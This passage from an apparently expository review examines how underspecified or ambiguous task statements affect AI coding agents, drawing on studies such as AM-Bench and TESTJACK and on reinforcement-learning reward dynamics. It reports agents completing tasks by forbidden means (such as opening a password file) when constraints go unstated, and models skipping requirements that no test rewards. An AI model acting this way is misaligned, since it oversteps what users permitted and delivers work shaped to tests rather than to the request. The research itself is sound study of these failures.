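- Constraint: the rules and limits to follow. "List top customers" doesn't specify whether to rank them by revenue or by number of orders.
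- Input: where to find the material. "Use the latest dataset" doesn't specify which one.
- Context: background knowledge. "Send the report to the team" doesn't specify the team.

These kinds do not match the linguistic types one to one. "The latest dataset" and "the team" are pragmatic problems, because the reader has to work out what they refer to. "Book a reasonable flight", another of the constraint examples, is vague in the strict sense. The scheme sorts gaps by what an agent would have to ask about, which helps in writing a question, whereas the linguistic types describe why the sentence leaves the gap. Pu and colleagues explicitly exclude sentences with several complete and valid readings.

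They made 285 incomplete tasks by deleting one or two pieces of information from tasks in three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of online tools, TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work, and SWE-bench Pro. Agents then attempted each new version several times to show whether the missing information mattered. The researchers discarded versions in which the deletion had created a different but clear task, such as listing all users instead of users aged 18 to 34. Orchid's example about the product of a number's digits would have failed this check. The check removed 18 of 233 candidates on TheAgentCompany.

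The table shows the average share of tasks that a model solved in at least one of three attempts without asking questions. The models were Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Flash, and GPT-5.2, but Opus was not tested on SWE-bench Pro.

| Missing information | MCP-Atlas | TheAgentCompany | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 60% | 91% |
| Goal | 43% | 31% | 61% |
| Constraint | 33% | 43% | 75% |
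| Input | 40% | 30% | 84% |
| Context | 83% | no tasks | 81% |

The most damaging kind of gap varies by task. In software repair, a missing goal does the most damage and a missing input does little, probably because the agent can search the program for the right file. The figures for missing context appear to come from only about 12 tasks in each benchmark. The overall losses are a poor guide to losses on ordinary requests, because Pu and colleagues chose how many harmful and harmless gaps to include.

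They also compared deleting details with wording them more loosely on tasks from TheAgentCompany. One task is to colour a spreadsheet's header sky blue, with the exact colour code given. The altered versions remove the colour or replace it with either "a specific shade of blue" or "an appropriate color". Across all the tasks of this kind, Gemini 3 Flash solved 29.6% after deletion, 27.5% with generic phrases like "an appropriate color", and 19.2% with phrases like "a specific shade of blue". Pu and colleagues suggest that a phrase such as "the file" leads an agent to make a confident wrong assumption, whereas a missing detail may be easier to notice.

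### Ambiguous wording beside missing information

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *AM-BENCH*. They adapted 48 tasks, such as setting folder permissions or transcribing audio, and wrote seven versions of each. One version is complete. In each of the other six, the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. Five models (two from DeepSeek, two GPT-5.6 models and GLM-5.3) attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, the programs that manage a model's tools and memory, for a total of 20,160 runs.

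A run succeeds if the agent finishes the task and obeys its constraints, such as not opening a file of passwords. The constraints apply in every version, even those that don't state them.

| Version | Finished the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
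| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Missing information led to fewer successes than ambiguous wording, whether it affected the goal, the constraints or the context. Unclear goals mostly stopped agents from finishing. Unclear constraints hardly did, but agents finished the work by forbidden means. Unclear context required the most computation, averaging about 67,000 more tokens (pieces of text that a model processes) than the complete version.

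The 0.0% result shows that agents don't assume a general rule of using only what someone has allowed. But without the constraints, the request doesn't contain the prohibition, so an agent that used the restricted tool may have understood everything it received correctly.

Part of the difference between missing and ambiguous goals arises because some agents sensibly asked what to do, got no answer, and had their tasks counted as unfinished. Huang and colleagues used these agents' results on the complete version of each task to estimate how they would have done with the full information. On this estimate, success with missing goals rises from 12.5% to 36.6%, above the 31.6% for ambiguous goals. Success with missing constraints reaches only 3.2% by the same estimate, because agents rarely asked about them.

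The conflict with Pu and colleagues' result may come partly from how the studies use their labels. In AM-Bench, one ambiguous version asks for a suitable summary instead of an exact count of a file's lines, and the missing version names the file but not what to produce. The ambiguous wording still narrows the choice, whereas a phrase such as "a specific shade of blue" implies that one answer is right without helping the agent find it. By the identity test, "a suitable summary" is also general rather than ambiguous, so the experiment mostly compares a broad request with no request. The two studies also used different tasks, and Pu and colleagues compared wordings on only one model.

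### Underspecified tasks that no test reveals

DeepSWE's creators wrote the benchmark from scratch, partly to avoid tests that depend on one developer's choices. In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for gaps in DeepSWE's 113 tasks by studying solutions that had passed the official tests. An AI agent wrote more tests for requirements the official tests don't cover, and kept only the tests that the benchmark's own solution passed.

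If a passing solution then failed, the researchers had to decide whether the solution or the statement was at fault. If a clause of the statement contained the requirement that the solution missed, they judged the solution wrong. If no clause contained it and more than half of the models also missed it, they called the requirement ambiguous and the statement underspecified.

By this rule, 29 of the 113 statements (25.7%) were underspecified, so writing tasks from scratch doesn't solve the problem. These gaps don't lower any model's score because no official test checks them. In the pylint case, by contrast, the test checks something that nobody needed to know.

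Yao and colleagues describe two of the tasks in detail, and the two need different labels:

- Textual is a library for building programs that run in a text window. The task adds a property called `is_following_end` to a log display, to show whether the display is following the newest entries. The property could mean that the display is at the end, or that it is at the end and will scroll automatically when new entries arrive. With automatic scrolling off, an empty log gives "true" under the first reading and "false" under the second. The benchmark's solution uses the second, but all 30 solutions examined use the first. This is lexical ambiguity in a name, and a rare documented example in a task that nobody meant to be ambiguous.
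- Updo is a program that monitors websites. The task adds a counter for successful checks after a failure. When the second success triggers a recovery report, the counter in the report could read 2, or 0 if the program has already reset it. The benchmark's solution gives 0, and all seven solutions examined give 2. The statement says nothing about when to reset this counter, so this is missing information.

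One sentence and an example would close both gaps. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the second criterion is imperfect. Models may recognize a requirement but skip it because no test rewards it or because their instructions call for small changes. They may also misread a statement in the same way. The 29 tasks may therefore include some whose statements a careful person would find clear. The rule also can't detect a gap that most models fill in the intended way.

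*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) uses a stricter criterion, under which a task is underspecified if necessary information can be inferred only from the solution or the tests. A task can therefore be underspecified even if a solver guesses the missing information correctly. But the criterion depends on what counts as necessary, and a detail that only the tests require may not count.

### What training on such tasks teaches

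Developers also use such tasks for reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 to attempts that pass the hidden tests and 0 to all others.

Suppose a model solves the pylint problem correctly in 40 of 100 attempts, but happens to name the function `get_annotation` in only two of them. Only those two get the reward. The other 38 correct solutions get nothing, just like the 60 wrong ones, so training teaches the model very little about how to fix the program and strongly pushes it towards one name.

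Where a statement has two sensible readings, as with the tied diving scores, the reward favours the one that the tests expect. In the simplest mathematical account, the model chooses the rewarded reading with probability *p*, and each round of training raises its log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), by

*η* · *p*(1 − *p*),

where *η* sets the size of the steps. With *η* = 1, a model that starts undecided, at 50%, chooses the rewarded reading 87% of the time after ten rounds. The push is strongest when the model has no preference, which is also when a question would be most useful.

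The reward also affects whether the model asks questions. If two readings are equally likely and nobody is there to answer, guessing earns 0.5 on average, while stopping to ask earns nothing. If somebody does answer and each question reduces the reward by *c*, asking earns 1 − *c*, which is better than guessing when *c* is below 0.5. Most training setups of the kind described here have nobody to answer questions.

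Current models differ widely in how often they ask questions. When Pu and colleagues let agents question a simulated user on the SWE-bench Pro tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Asking questions raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 69% to 91%, while Sonnet's stayed at 79%. These habits may come from training, but the experiment can't show that.

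A learned preference will serve most users well if it matches a convention that test writers and users mostly share, such as including both ends of a range. Aggarwal and Hu's method wrongly marked four tasks whose tests demand a particular order, message or structure that the task statement doesn't specify. Nearly all the top systems pass these tasks, presumably because they follow the usual practice or have memorized the original program. A learned preference is more likely to do harm when the rewarded choice was one developer's accident, such as the reset of Updo's counter.

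Developers of training sets know about the problem and filter for it:

- *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) started from 21,336 tasks and kept 7,249. The filters removed tasks in which the agent would have to guess a name, and tasks with unclear issues, but also very large changes and unreliable tests.
- Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-rebench V2*, built a set of 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages. Three language models rated each issue, and a task stayed only if all three found the issue clear enough to implement. The researchers also list the functions that the tests call, and label tasks whose tests seem too restrictive.
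- *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes rewriting underspecified statements where possible and excluding tasks whose faults remained.

These accounts don't show how common the fault is. The first set lost 66% of its tasks, but that figure combines the effects of several filters. There seems to be no published estimate of the share of training tasks that reward an unstated reading. *SWE-RM* (2025) warns that most training data in this field come from automated pipelines whose tests nobody has checked, so the feedback may be wrong.

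The original SWE-bench is the closest comparison for training sets because it comes from the same kind of source. The two inspections of its statements found missing information in 10% and 38% of them, depending on the selection and the reviewers' strictness. A filter that reads only the issue would also miss problems with acceptable statements but unfair tests, which made up at least 22.8% of those OpenAI reviewed. If training sets resemble SWE-bench before its screening, a substantial minority of their tasks would still reward something the statement leaves open, even after such a filter.

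A team can repair these tasks by adding the missing detail to the statement or by loosening the test. Adding the detail teaches the model to follow written requirements, but then it rarely practises on the incomplete requests that users send. Loosening the test keeps the request as it was and rewards every acceptable solution, though it may also pass some wrong ones. When the readings conflict, as with `is_following_end`, a looser test would reward a program that some users don't want, and only the user can say which program is right.
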